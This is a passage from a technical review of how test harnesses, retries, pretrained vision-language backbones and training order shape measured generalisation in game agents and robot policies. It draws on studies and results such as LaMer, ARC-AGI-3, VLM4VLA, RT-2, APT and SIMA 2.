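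To see how γ affects exploration, suppose success is worth 1 point and ends the task. A guesser has a 50% chance of success on each attempt and learns nothing from failure. An explorer always fails its first attempt, which it spends gathering information, and then has a 90% chance of success on each later attempt.

| Strategy | Expected credit, γ = 0.6 | Expected credit, γ = 0.9 | Success on first attempt | Success within three |
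|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.70 | 0.83 | 50% | 87.5% |
| Explore first | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0% | 99% |

Training would favour guessing with γ = 0.6 and exploring with γ = 0.9. In the paper's experiments, 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and WebShop, while a higher value such as 0.9 was better in MineSweeper, where the agent has to uncover hidden cells.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with LaMer and with several ordinary algorithms. The strongest of these was GiGPO, which like GRPO compares groups of rollouts. LaMer used 8 groups of three attempts per task and GiGPO used 24 independent rollouts, so both learned from the same number of rollouts per update. LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts have to run one after another. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

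| Environment | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6, 43.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 52.0, 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0, 54.9, 55.1 | 44.1, 66.4, 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4, 74.6, 75.2 | 67.8, 84.4, 89.1 |

GiGPO beats LaMer by 8 points in MineSweeper and 6 in WebShop with one attempt, but LaMer leads by 19 and 14 points with three. First-attempt results alone would therefore have favored GiGPO in both environments.

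Extra attempts added only 2 to 3 points for GiGPO. The paper finds that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning vary their rollouts less than LaMer's do, which is consistent with their gaining little from a retry. Asking the untrained model to reflect didn't help much either. In Sokoban it reached 12.1% after three attempts with reflection and 12.9% with a plain prompt, so the benefit seems to depend on training the model to use its reflections.

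An agent's results also depend on what it remembers. In Sokoban, LaMer reached 34.8% within three attempts with only the records of earlier attempts, 56.4% with only the reflections, and 55.9% with both. In MineSweeper, the reflections alone beat the combination by 6 points. The researchers suspect that the shorter text gives clearer guidance.

LaMer also did better on the two ALFWorld task types withheld from training. It succeeded on 81.0% of Cool tasks, compared with 58.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 42.8% with prompting alone. On Pick2 tasks, the success rates were 50.2%, 36.0% and 21.2%. Its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning was 23 points on Cool and 14 on Pick2, compared with 2 to 22 points on the four task types used in training. When the researchers added boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper, LaMer was still ahead at the hardest settings, by about 10 points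 in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper.

These results are encouraging, but the table of ALFWorld scores doesn't give the number of attempts per task. If LaMer's agents had three attempts, much of their lead may come from retries, as it did in MineSweeper and WebShop. As in *OmniGameArena*, only the first attempt is strictly zero-shot. Retries also require an environment that can be reset and a signal of whether the agent has failed. A game can provide both, but an agent that books the wrong flight usually can't start again from the same state.

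### Unfamiliar commands and tools

A new action format can lower a score even if the agent could otherwise do the task, as happened with Lin, Sang and colleagues' Sokoban models. When the environment changes too, as it did for EnvScaler's agents in Wang and colleagues' tests, a low score doesn't show which change caused it.

An experimenter can separate the effect of a new query format from the effect of a new environment by testing the agent in its old environment with the new format. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its usual tasks, 60% of the same tasks with renamed commands, and 40% of tasks in a new environment that uses the renamed commands. Then 30 of the 50 percentage points lost could come from the commands alone. This split is approximate because an agent might handle either change alone but fail when both occur together.

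### ARC-AGI-3 and its hidden games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a striking recent example of a benchmark whose scores depend on the harness. It consists of turn-based puzzle games on a coloured grid. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. According to the blogger ddxgz, there are 135 games, divided into public, semi-private and fully private sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The main scores come from the semi-private games. ARC Prize doesn't publish these, but testing a commercial model on them means sending them to the model's provider.

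An agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). This is plausible because about half of the people who finish a level need more actions than the median, and others never finish it.

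The best scores on the semi-private games rose rapidly in 2026. The table gives results from what is now called the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every developer's models.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at the March release (as rescored in April) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (24 July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 62.7% |

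The first score is from the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. Those for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the testing window was so short that there was only time to test Opus 5 at "high" reasoning effort. The maximum effort in the results for ARC Prize's other benchmarks is one step higher.

### Two settings and a threefold difference

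OpenAI's researchers were puzzled by Sol's 7.8%, because the model had already beaten much longer games such as *Pokémon FireRed*. After examining its rollouts, they attributed the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

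OpenAI then built its own harness, which kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction (summarising a long history and continuing from the summary). On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

These runs used the same model and the same games, so prior knowledge of the public games can't easily explain the difference. But both settings changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also ran this test on its own model.

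According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use standardised settings, without provider-specific features, to keep comparisons fair. Part of the dispute was over whether those settings were neutral, and specifically whether ARC Prize accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's. If it did, the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% may partly reflect the difference in interfaces.

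### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The table gives ARC Prize's results on the semi-private games and the total cost of each run in thousands of dollars.

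| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. The choice of harness makes a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. The amount of reasoning barely affects the score with the Provider Adapter but affects it a lot with the Standard harness, where, oddly, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off writes its thoughts into its notes, which the harness keeps, whereas at low effort it reasons privately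 and the result is lost. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, and the scores alone can't confirm it.

Better memory also saved time. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses across the public and semi-private games. On those combinations, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

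At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model works out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games eventually but to explore far more than people do.

In the Standard harness, good notes are crucial because they carry the model's plans and conclusions from one action to the next. Astra invented a shorthand to record positions, the lengths of moving parts and the order of planned moves. ARC Prize saw similar behaviour in other models but found Astra's notes unusually precise.

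A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra built a route finder, then added code for combat and for predicting patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against its observations of the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers could not run code.

Scores from other harnesses vary even more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes entries from April and May 2026 that scored from 5.2% to 95.3% on the public games. These entries differ in more than the harness, so the range doesn't measure the harness's effect. ARC Prize describes the harness behind the 95.3% entry as having human intelligence built into it.

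### What the two Astra scores mean

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. OpenAI had already argued that tests should use retained reasoning and compaction because its models train with them and its products use them. On this view, the Standard harness tests models in a setup that no product uses.

ARC Prize wants to compare models through the same minimal interface, which it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to use to solve the games. It treats how models perform with their provider's own features as a separate question, and now publishes scores for both. It calls Astra a major advance but doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

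Both scores are legitimate measures of generalisation. The Provider Adapter gives the model no information about the games. It preserves what the model worked out earlier in the same rollout, which Kirk and colleagues' definition of a zero-shot test allows. The higher score is more relevant to someone who will use Astra with those features. The Standard score partly measures how well a model trained with its reasoning retained performs when the harness discards that reasoning, which is generalisation to an unfamiliar interface rather than an unfamiliar game.

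Scores from different harnesses are not directly comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement in one generation of models.

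### Settings to fix before comparing two scores

A transfer gain is meaningful only if the agent is tested the same way before and after training. Both tests need the same reasoning setting, rules for keeping history, turn limit, temperature, and commands, and a list of valid commands must be provided in both or in neither. They also need the same number of attempts and the same rules for what the agent remembers between attempts. For a robot, the number of actions carried out per query and the time each query takes must also match. If two studies differ in any of these, their gains may differ even if training had the same effect in both.

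If one agent was trained with reasoning retained and another without it, testing them with the same harness favours one of them. Testing each agent with both harnesses shows whether their ranking depends on the harness. For Sol and Astra, the only missing result is Sol's score on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter.

Another approach is to let each agent use its best settings, as the robot study VLM4VLA does when it takes the best of three chunk schedules. This avoids penalising a policy for a schedule that doesn't suit it, but the experimenter should choose the settings in held-in environments. The best of several scores on the test environments is likely to be too high, because some of its lead over the others will be luck. Choosing settings this way also requires trying the agent in the test environment several times first, which a person using it in a new home can't do.

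## Comparing agents with and without a pretrained backbone

Many recent robot policies start from a pretrained backbone, usually a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and outputs text. Developers add an action head, a smaller network that converts the backbone's internal signals into movements, and train the combination on recorded demonstrations to produce a vision-language-action model. A backbone that has learned from web pictures what mugs look like might help a robot find a mug in a kitchen that wasn't in its demonstrations.

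The demonstrations and the action head also contribute to a policy's score in that kitchen, so a good score doesn't prove that the backbone helped. To isolate the backbone's effect, an experimenter has to keep the other two fixed and compare policies in one of three ways.

| Comparison | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained or random starting weights | The value of pretraining for that network | Whether a smaller network could do as well without pretraining |
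| One pretrained backbone or another | Which backbone suits the task better | Why, since backbones differ in size, design and training data |
| Frozen or fine-tuned backbone | Whether robot training improves or damages the pretrained features | Whether those features are better than random ones |

Pretraining can help a policy learn its task, help it cope with new environments, or both. Let B(C) be the pretrained policy's score in a set of environments C, minus the score there of the same network trained from random weights. Then

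B(Test) − B(Train) = Gap(random start) − Gap(pretrained start)

Suppose a pretrained policy succeeds in 90% of trials in training scenes and 60% in new ones, while a policy without pretraining succeeds in 60% and 30%. Pretraining raises the success rate by 30 percentage points in both settings, but the generalisation gap, the drop from training scenes to new ones, is also 30 points for both policies. Pretraining has improved the policy without making it less dependent on its training scenes. Studies often leave out the training-scene scores needed to show this.

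A randomly initialized network is rarely a useful control for agents that act through text, because it would first have to learn to read its instructions and write a valid command. Xi et al. and Liu et al. instead compared each language-model agent with the pretrained model it was trained from.

### RT-2 and its from-scratch control

*RT-2* (2023), from Google DeepMind, is an early comparison of a pretrained model with one trained from scratch, starting with random weights. The robot data came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months, and the tests used unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. A model with 5 billion weights succeeded in 9% of these tests when trained from scratch and 42% when fine-tuned from a pretrained vision-language model. Mixing the original web data into the robot training raised this to 44%, but with about 280 test tasks, that difference could easily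 be chance. After the 9% result, the team did not train its 55-billion-weight model from scratch.

The control trained from scratch probably exaggerates the value of the backbone, because few developers would choose a network with 5 billion weights to learn from robot data alone. RT-1, an earlier policy with 35 million weights and no vision-language backbone, was trained on the same robot data and matched the main RT-2 models on familiar tasks. Under unfamiliar conditions, those models did about twice as well as RT-1, whereas the comparison with the control suggests that the backbone improved success almost fivefold.

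Pretraining helped the robot recognise things, but did not teach it to move in new ways. Its physical skills remained those in the demonstrations.

### One pipeline for many backbones

RT-2's experiment covered one family of backbones. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 vision-language models, including versions with extra training. The researchers worked at Tsinghua University and on Alibaba's Qwen team, which made six of the nine basic backbones.

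Their pipeline gives the backbone one camera image, the instruction and a learnable marker called an action query. A small network reads the backbone's final internal signal at that marker and outputs an action chunk. This adds less than 1% to the number of weights. Training adjusts the whole model to imitate demonstrations. The policy receives no information about the robot's joints, so it has to rely on what the backbone extracts from the image.

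The head is deliberately simple. Many robot policies use a diffusion or flow-matching head, which starts from random noise and refines it into movements. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly tested one such policy, π0, from the same starting conditions, its success rate varied by up to 20 points either way.

They used three simulated benchmarks, which differ in how unfamiliar the test is.

| Benchmark | Training data | Test | What is new in the test |
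|---|---|---|---|
| Calvin | Tabletop scenes A, B and C | 1,000 sequences of five tasks in scene D | The scene, mainly its colours |
| SimplerEnv Bridge | Recordings of a real robot | 96 trials in a simulated copy | Simulated images in place of real ones |
| Libero-10 | Ten long tabletop tasks | 500 trials of the same tasks | The starting positions |

Only Calvin withholds an entire scene from the same simulator. Even there, the robot and the kinds of task stay the same.

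Zhang and colleagues also trained three of the networks from random weights. Calvin scores are the average number of tasks completed out of five, and SimplerEnv scores are success rates in percent.

| Network | Calvin, pretrained | Calvin, from scratch | SimplerEnv, pretrained | SimplerEnv, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.8 | 18.2 |
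| PaliGemma-1 | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.3 | 14.5 |

The drops are too large to be chance, but they may overstate what pretraining contributes. The from-scratch runs used the same learning rate and other settings as the pretrained runs. Zhang and colleagues had checked these settings on pretrained models, but a network with random weights often needs a different learning rate and longer training. The paper concludes that pretraining is essential for generalisation, but it gives no scores for scenes A, B and C, so the networks trained from scratch may have learned the tasks badly in every scene.

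All these scores are also somewhat too high, because each is the best result across three chunk schedules (the full chunk, half of it or a single movement) and all saved versions of the policy. In SimplerEnv, each score is the best of 30 results, from ten versions and three schedules. If the true success rate were always 50% and the results were independent, the best of 30 would average about 60%. The actual bias is probably smaller, because versions of the same policy behave alike. The bias affects close rankings between backbones much more than the gap of about 30 points between pretrained and random weights.

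*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second matched comparison with Qwen3-VL-4B. The researchers used a simple head and a diffusion head, and averaged three evaluation runs instead of picking the best. Their third benchmark, RoboCasa, has 24 household tasks for a simulated humanoid. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Simple head, from scratch | Simple head, pretrained | Diffusion head, from scratch | Diffusion head, pretrained |
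|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-10 | 66.6 | 92.4 | 68.6 | 91.8 |
| SimplerEnv Bridge | 19.4 | 45.8 | 28.9 | 50.5 |
| RoboCasa | 20.3 | 49.5 | 30.1 | 51.7 |

Pretraining adds 23 to 26 points on Libero-10, where the tasks are the same as in training. Much of that gain must come from helping the policy learn the tasks at all. On the other two benchmarks, pretraining helps less with the diffusion head than with the simple one, so an experiment with a single head can't show how much a backbone helps in general.

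### Whether a better vision-language model makes a better robot

Zhang and colleagues also compared each backbone's robot scores with its general ability, measured mostly by tests of answering questions about pictures. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero-10. They conclude that general ability is a poor predictor of robot control.

The evidence for this conclusion is weakest on Calvin, the benchmark with a new scene, where the correlation is strong. But that correlation depends partly on how the researchers scored three of the nine backbones. The two PaliGemma models and Kosmos-2 had results only on narrower sets of tests, so the researchers reduced their ability scores by a factor they chose. These three also did worst on Calvin. Among the six Qwen models, the smallest, Qwen3-VL-2B, had the best Calvin score, with 4.14 tasks, compared with 4.08 for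 the largest, which has 30 billion weights.

On the other two benchmarks, nine backbones are too few to rule out a moderate positive relationship. Kosmos-2, with 1.7 billion weights, had the highest success rate in SimplerEnv at 60.4% and one of the highest on Libero-10, but the lowest of the nine on Calvin. With 96 trials per policy in SimplerEnv, the standard error of the difference between two success rates is about 7 points, and the nine backbones' success rates span only 16 points.

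The Libero-10 ranking is also open to doubt because it may depend on the training pipeline. Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded in 44.4% of Libero-10 trials with Zhang and colleagues' pipeline and 92.4% with Lin and colleagues', though both teams gave it a single picture and no joint positions. That 48-point difference is far larger than the 13-point spread between the backbones in *VLM4VLA*, so the order of the backbones might well change with another pipeline.

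### Extra training on robot-related questions

Developers sometimes train a vision-language model on questions about space, objects or robots before giving it an action head. To test whether this helps, Zhang and colleagues tried seven versions of this training on Qwen2.5-VL and measured the resulting policies on the Calvin benchmark.

| Extra training | Backbone | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
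| RoboPoint: pointing to a described location | 3B | −0.07 |
| Vica-332k: judging sizes and distances | 3B | −0.01 |
| BridgeVQA: comparing the distance, size and depth of objects | 3B | −0.09 |
| Robo2VLM: answering questions about robot recordings | 3B | −0.10 |
| RoboBrain2: pointing, planning and marking paths | 7B | −0.17 |
| Omni-Generation: drawing pictures, depth maps and object outlines | 7B | −0.18 |
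| VQA-Mix: robot-related and general questions together | 7B | −0.08 |

The extra training often improved the skill it targeted. RoboPoint, for example, made the 3B model about 20% better at pointing. But none of the seven improved control. With 1,000 test sequences, the standard error of a difference is roughly 0.07 tasks, so only the losses from RoboBrain2 and Omni-Generation are clearly larger than chance would explain. The evidence that such training doesn't help control is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms it.

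Lin and colleagues found more mixed results when they trained Qwen3-VL-4B on seven kinds of question or prediction task. Each kind raised the Libero-10 score, by 0.6 to 4.0 points, but nearly all lowered the SimplerEnv score, by as much as 8 points for planning questions with the simple head. Changes on RoboCasa were small. Locating objects named in the instruction was the most reliable kind of training, and combining it with questions about the robot's own hand and nearby objects worked best. Training on all seven kinds together worked less well than training on this pair, even with the same total number of examples.

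The two studies share no benchmark for this question, and Lin and colleagues kept most of the backbone's weights fixed during the extra training. Either difference could explain why Lin and colleagues found some gains. They suggest that each benchmark has its own main difficulty, and that extra training helps only when it addresses that difficulty.

### Freezing the vision encoder

A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a language model, which processes these numbers together with the text. Zhang and colleagues repeated the robot training with the vision encoder frozen, so training changed only the rest of the model.

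| Backbone | Calvin, all trained | Calvin, encoder frozen | SimplerEnv, all trained | SimplerEnv, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8 | 25.5 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3 | 13.3 |

Freezing the encoder lowered every backbone's Calvin score by at least a quarter and its SimplerEnv score by nearly half or more. Freezing the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, made little difference. The number of trainable weights can't explain the loss, because the 7B model with a frozen encoder still had 7.6 billion trainable weights and did worse than the fully trained 3B model. PaliGemma with a frozen pretrained encoder scored 0.50 tasks, below the 1.13 for PaliGemma trained entirely from scratch, so pretrained features can be worse than none when they are frozen.

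One possible reason is that the encoders had learned mainly from real photographs and had to interpret simulated images. To test this, Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot movements, written as text-like codes, from real pictures. They then trained the usual policy with the encoder frozen. When only the language model had been trained in the first stage, the policy succeeded in 28.0% of SimplerEnv trials, about the same as without that stage (27.6%). When the encoder had been trained too, success rose to 45.7%.

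They conclude that features for answering questions lack details that a robot needs for control, even in real pictures. The result supports this, but the first stage used the same recordings as the policy training. The result shows that the encoder had to learn from those recordings at some point, but it doesn't show that the new features would work for other robots or tasks. When the encoder remained trainable in both stages, the first stage added only 3.1 points, which could be due to chance.

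### Pretrained vision encoders in reinforcement learning

The robot policies discussed so far all learned by imitation. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) tested pretrained encoders in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict how its environment responds and uses these predictions to improve its policy. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they report that agents with frozen pretrained encoders learned no faster and generalised no better than agents whose encoders started from random weights.

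Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the tests had differed too little from training. In the earlier study, agents trained on 80% of the variations in features such as object colour and position, and were tested on the remaining 20%. They had therefore seen every kind of variation during training, though not every instance.

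Jones and colleagues used DreamerV3, one of the two algorithms in that study. DreamerV3 trains its policy on rollouts generated by its own prediction network. They replaced its small image encoder with DINOv2 or CLIP, which were pretrained on hundreds of millions of images in total. They tested each encoder with all layers frozen, with the last quarter of the layers fine-tuned, and with all layers fine-tuned. They trained three agents per configuration, each with a different random seed.

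In a simulated tabletop task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target. The easy test used new objects and positions, and the hard test also replaced the light wooden table with a darker one. The encoder trained from scratch did best in training conditions and beat the pretrained encoders in the easy test, much as Schneider and colleagues had found. On the dark table, it lost 106% of its advantage over a random policy, so it did worse than random actions. Fully fine-tuned encoders failed too. Frozen and partly tuned encoders kept much of their performance, and partly tuned DINOv2 had the smallest drop, at 28%.

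Agents with failing encoders tended to turn the wrist camera away from the dark table. For the agent with the CLIP encoder, this may be because it came to rely on details of the wood grain during full fine-tuning. Attention maps show that the encoder attended more to the table and less to the object afterward.

The second task was driving on a simulated motorway, with training in bright, mostly clear weather. The encoder trained from scratch did not score highest even in training conditions. Its score fell by 79% in moderately bad weather and 87% in the worst weather, which included fog at night. With frozen DINOv2, the score fell by only 6% and 33%. Fully fine-tuned encoders still worked in moderately bad weather but failed in the worst. Jones and colleagues count even the moderately bad weather as a severe shift, because nothing like it occurred in training.

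The study measured how much each encoder had forgotten by using its features to classify ordinary photographs. Fully fine-tuned encoders did very badly at this. Classification accuracy correlated with the driving score under the most severe shift (0.92) and with the tabletop score (0.86). This is consistent with forgetting causing the failures, but there were only six configurations (two encoders, each with three levels of tuning). Freezing an encoder prevents any forgetting, yet partial tuning scored higher than freezing under the most severe shift in three of the four combinations of encoder and task.

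The comparison with random weights is less controlled than the one between levels of tuning, because the encoder trained from scratch was a different type of network, had a quarter as many weights as DINOv2, and took lower-resolution images. A randomly initialised copy of DINOv2 would have separated the effect of pretraining from the effect of the design.

Jones and colleagues also summarise earlier studies of imitation and of reinforcement learning without a prediction network. In the studies that measured generalisation, pretrained encoders consistently improved it. In one of these, by Dasari and colleagues, policies trained from scratch averaged 0% success across three tasks. Pretrained encoders sped up learning less consistently. Schäfer and colleagues compared agents imitating play in modern video games and found that pretrained encoders did not reduce the amount of data required.

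These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that freezing the encoder hurt performance even in a new scene. The conflict may arise partly because Calvin's training scenes already differ in colour, so another set of colours is a familiar kind of change. But freezing also hurt performance in SimplerEnv, where the move from real to simulated pictures was new. The studies also differ in their encoders and training methods. Zhang and colleagues tested only fully frozen or fully trainable encoders, not the partial tuning that often worked best for Jones and colleagues.

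### How robot training damages a backbone

An action head usually starts from random weights, and training on its early mistakes can change the backbone. Suppose a signal f in the backbone equals 1 when a mug is on the left, and the correct action, moving left, is also coded as 1. The head outputs vf, where v is a weight. Training reduces the error ½(vf − 1)² by changing f in proportion to −v(vf − 1).

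If v starts at −0.5, the output is −0.5 and the change in f is proportional to −0.75. With a step size of 0.1, f falls from 1 to 0.925, while v rises from −0.5 to −0.35. The signal about the mug was correct, but training weakens it until v becomes positive. In a large backbone, such updates can alter many useful signals before the head has learned to use them. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes a growing practice of blocking these updates so that errors in the action head don't change the backbone.

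*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies another cause in the robot data. A demonstration with 200 frames contains 200 pictures and 200 actions but just one instruction. If demonstrations that show a drawer nearly always come with the instruction to open it, the policy can predict the action from the picture alone. It may then open the drawer whatever the user asks. Mixing question-answering data into the robot training, as RT-2 did with its web data, helps the backbone retain its language ability, but developers have to store this data, train on it and find a suitable ratio of it to robot data.

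Another way to limit the damage is to change fewer weights. Lin and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA in the extra training that comes before policy training. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix fixed and trains only two narrow matrices, whose product it adds to the original. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and narrow matrices of width 16, it trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. LoRA produced a more reliable starting point for the robot policy than full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning damaged weaker backbones more than stronger ones, and the weaker ones also benefited less from LoRA.

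### Training the action head first

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, address both causes by teaching the action head to move before it receives any instructions. The method follows Bayes' rule, which splits the policy into two factors:

π(action | picture, instruction) ∝ π(action | picture) × L(instruction | picture, action)

The first factor describes which actions make sense in the scene, and L describes how well the instruction fits each action. Suppose a mug and a plate are equally likely targets from the picture alone. If the words "fetch the plate" are nine times as likely to accompany a reach for the plate as a reach for the mug, the policy should choose the plate with 90% probability.

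In the first stage, the researchers freeze the backbone and train the head to predict actions from pictures only. In the second, they add layers, include the instruction as an input, and train the full policy. They don't build a separate network for L, so although Bayes' rule motivates the order of training, the trained policy may not follow the rule.

Experiments in a simulated pick-and-place task tested the two-stage method with and without updates to the backbone. The table gives success rates in percent.

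| Training | Backbone updates | New objects | New containers | New objects and environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | Allowed | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| One stage | Blocked | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Two stages | Blocked | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Two stages | Allowed | 84 | 92 | 58 |

Blocking the updates alone helped little and greatly reduced success with new containers. Training in two stages improved every score, whether or not the backbone could change. Damage to the backbone from a random head is therefore only part of the problem, because the head can learn to ignore the instruction even when the backbone is protected. The two-stage policies were also trained for an extra phase on half of the data, which may explain part of their advantage.

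LIBERO-PRO is a harder test because it swaps the positions of objects or asks for a different object in a familiar scene, so repeating a movement from training fails. π0 had a 0% success rate throughout. π0.5, a later policy that blocks updates from its action head to the backbone, averaged 11%, and the best version of APT averaged 27%.

On a real robot, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 pick-and-place trials with unfamiliar objects, while π0.5 succeeded in 36. Some of the trials also had new containers or surroundings. The two policies also differ in design and earlier training, so the simulated comparison is better evidence for the two-stage method.

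### When a random backbone is enough

In some control tasks, a backbone may need no training. Park and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Backbone via Shared Network*, froze a backbone with random weights and trained only the linear layers before and after it. In the physics simulator MuJoCo, where bodies had to reach goals or target speeds, this method performed as well as standard reinforcement learning. A random network computes many combinations of its inputs, and the final layer can learn to select the useful ones.

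Park and Lee also prove that, under restrictive assumptions, linear changes before and after one task's policy can turn it into the policy for another. Their proof requires the two tasks to be identical except for a reordering of the states. They acknowledge that such pairs are rare and offer the result as intuition for why the method works.

These tasks normally supply positions and speeds as numbers, so the agent has no picture or instruction to interpret. The new layers are also trained on the new task, so the test measures adaptation rather than zero-shot generalisation. A backbone trained on related control tasks helped substantially more when the agent had to imitate demonstrations from a narrow range of situations than when it used reinforcement learning, which let it collect more varied experience.

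## Complete agents tested in withheld games and unfamiliar homes

Someone who buys a cleaning robot needs to know how well it will work in their own kitchen, and developers can estimate this by testing the complete agent in places where it hasn't trained. Such tests are closer to real use than a comparison of backbones, but they don't isolate what each component contributes, as changing one component at a time does. A new agent usually differs from its predecessor in its model, data and training method, so a higher score in a new place doesn't show which of these made the difference.

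### SIMA 2 and its training games

Google DeepMind's first SIMA agent (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) played commercial 3D games by watching the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It learned over 600 skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of its successor, *SIMA 2* (2025). The SIMA Team (2025), in a paper also titled *SIMA 2*, explain how they built and tested the new agent.

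SIMA 2's backbone is Gemini Flash-Lite, a smaller and generally less capable model than Gemini Pro. The team chose it for speed, because a game keeps running while the agent computes its next move. The agent receives pictures of the screen but no data from inside the game. It writes its actions in chunks of text, which software turns into key presses and mouse movements. Every game uses this interface, so a withheld game has new pictures, menus and rules but the same action format.

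The training environments were three research simulators and seven commercial games, including *Valheim*, *No Man's Sky* and *Goat Simulator 3*. The team first gave the agent supervised training on a mixture of data:

- recordings of people playing, some of them made by pairs in which one person gave instructions and the other played
- a smaller set of recordings to which Gemini Pro had added written reasoning and dialogue
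- Gemini's ordinary pretraining data, to preserve the backbone's general abilities.

Reinforcement learning followed, on tasks where a program could check success. It took place only in the training environments.

Even there, the tests began from saved game states that were not in the training data. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. The time limits lowered the human scores somewhat, since a few tasks allowed only three seconds.

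### Results in ASKA and Minecraft

The team withheld *Minecraft* and *ASKA*, a game about building a Viking village, from training. In *ASKA*, a program judged success mainly from text on the screen. In *Minecraft*, the team used 50 fighting, harvesting and crafting tasks from the MineDojo benchmark, each with 15 random seeds, for a total of 750 starting configurations.

They also recruited people who played video games but had never played these two, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. Only their first attempts counted, because people learned a game's layout and rules within two or three tasks.

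| Player | *ASKA* | MineDojo |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 1 | Mostly limited to the simplest tasks, such as opening the map | Completed 2 of 50 kinds of task |
| SIMA 2 | More than 10 points above SIMA 1 | Completed 26 of 50 kinds of task, more than 10 points above SIMA 1 |
| New human players | About 32% (25 tasks) | About 19% (16 tasks) |

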